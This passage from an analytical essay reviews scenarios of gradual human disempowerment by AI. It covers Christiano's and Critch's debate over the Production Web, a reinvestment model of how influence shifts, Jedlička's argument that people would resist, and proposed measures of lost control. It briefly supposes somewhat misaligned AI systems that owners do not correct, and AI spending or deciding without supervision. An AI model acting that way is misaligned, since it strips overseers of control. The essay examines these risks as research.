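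Perfectly loyal AI systems can still harm their owners. Imagine 1,000 companies, each with one owner and one AI system. Polluting earns a company's owner 10 but does 100 of damage, spread evenly over all 1,000 owners. Each system can truthfully tell its owner that polluting is worthwhile, because the owner gains 10 and loses only 0.1 from their own company's pollution. But if every company pollutes, each owner gains 10 and loses 100.

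But a loyal and intelligent AI would also tell its owner to support a ban. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that governments would get the same advice. A few large states control most of the world's economic and military power, so a deal would be possible with only a few leaders' agreement. These states have regulated companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and honest AI advisers would tell leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century that rival cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

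Christiano also doubted that ruthless companies would outgrow humane ones quickly. Looking after people costs something, but perhaps not much. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to the share of income its owner reinvests. If the average owner reinvests a fraction S of their income and one owner reinvests only s, then by the time the economy has grown by a factor of G, that owner's share of it has changed by a factor of

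G^(s/S − 1)

The table shows what happens to owners who spend more than others on human needs, if the average owner reinvests 99% and the economy grows 10,000-fold.

| Share of income reinvested | Share of the economy, compared with the start | Wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | About 6,900 times |
| 90% | 43% | About 4,300 times |
| 75% | 11% | About 1,100 times |
| 50% | 1% | About 100 times |

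Christiano's rougher estimate was that an owner who reinvested 95% would lose about half their share. On either estimate, an owner can spend modestly on human needs and remain influential. One who spends half of their income becomes very rich but loses nearly all influence, which is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. The calculation assumes that nobody takes the owner's property by force or by changing the law. It also doesn't cover people who start with no shares.

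Critch had another reason to expect the ruthless companies to win. Simple goals such as higher production are easier to agree on than complex ones such as human flourishing, so the production-minded parts of rival societies might cooperate better than the societies themselves. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that an American manufacturer would lose money if it gave its methods to a Chinese one, and that if it sold them at a profit instead, it would be doing what an AI loyal to its American owners would do.

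Christiano is more convincing on this part of the argument, because Critch doesn't explain why competing companies would help one another at their own expense. But Critch's point about degrees of alignment still holds. The Production Web is plausible if AI systems are somewhat misaligned and competition discourages owners from correcting them, but much less plausible if reliable alignment takes little money or effort.

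### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out how societies respond to change. Jedlička accepts that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe ways for damage to spread, but objects that they include only feedback loops that make things worse and omit negative feedback, in which harm provokes a reaction that limits it. Jedlička argues that they therefore portray people as largely passive.

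Past protests by workers give us good reason to expect that people will resist AI. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Highly skilled workers may find it easier to organise than the Luddites did. People may also resist AI because they feel it restricts their freedom, even if it hasn't taken their jobs.

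The reaction would vary from place to place. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and doubts that disempowerment would be uniform and worldwide. Some people would defend AI, including workers whose jobs depended on it and users who had grown attached to AI companions. This might lead to open conflict between supporters and opponents.

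Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could transform society before the technology arrives, and calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". If enough people act on the belief that very powerful AI is coming, they might slow it down, speed it up or prevent it. Predictions of disempowerment could then help prevent it, much as a forecast of a bank failure can help cause one.

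This correction is useful, but it applies to some scenarios more than others. In Christiano's slow failure, popular movements push for reform and some countries try to stop, and in one version of the Production Web people ask their governments to shut the companies down. These efforts fail because countries that hold back fall behind, or because people have come to depend on the companies. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest, but suggest AI surveillance and automated police could suppress it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would succeed.

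The Luddites only partly support Jedlička's argument, since Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will have the most power to resist early on, when the harm is hardest to see. Jedlička doesn't specify when resistance would be decisive, and accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

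### Evidence that human influence is falling

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence, but they don't measure a loss that AI has already caused. They give figures for pay and consumer spending as a baseline for measuring such a loss, and describe both as fairly stable. Some official measures of labour's share of American income have fallen since about 2000, but that decline began too early for modern AI to explain it.

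Stable or even rising wages wouldn't prove that people were keeping their influence. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. Wages then collapse before automation is complete. Pay can also stay the same while AI takes over decisions, as when a manager keeps drawing a salary but approves everything an AI recommends.

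Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose more direct measures that ordinary economic statistics don't cover, such as the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular culture that people create.

The evidence is stronger for the pressures behind the scenarios than for the scenarios themselves. Companies lobby against rules that would reduce their profits from AI, and states compete to develop it. Some people already treat chatbots as close friends or romantic partners. But people still make these choices, and strikes and new regulations show that they can also resist the pressures.

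Knowing how often people overrule the AI systems they rely on would help show whether they are losing control, although a low rate could simply mean that the advice is good. A clearer sign would be if a government or company tried to stop using an AI system in an essential service and couldn't.
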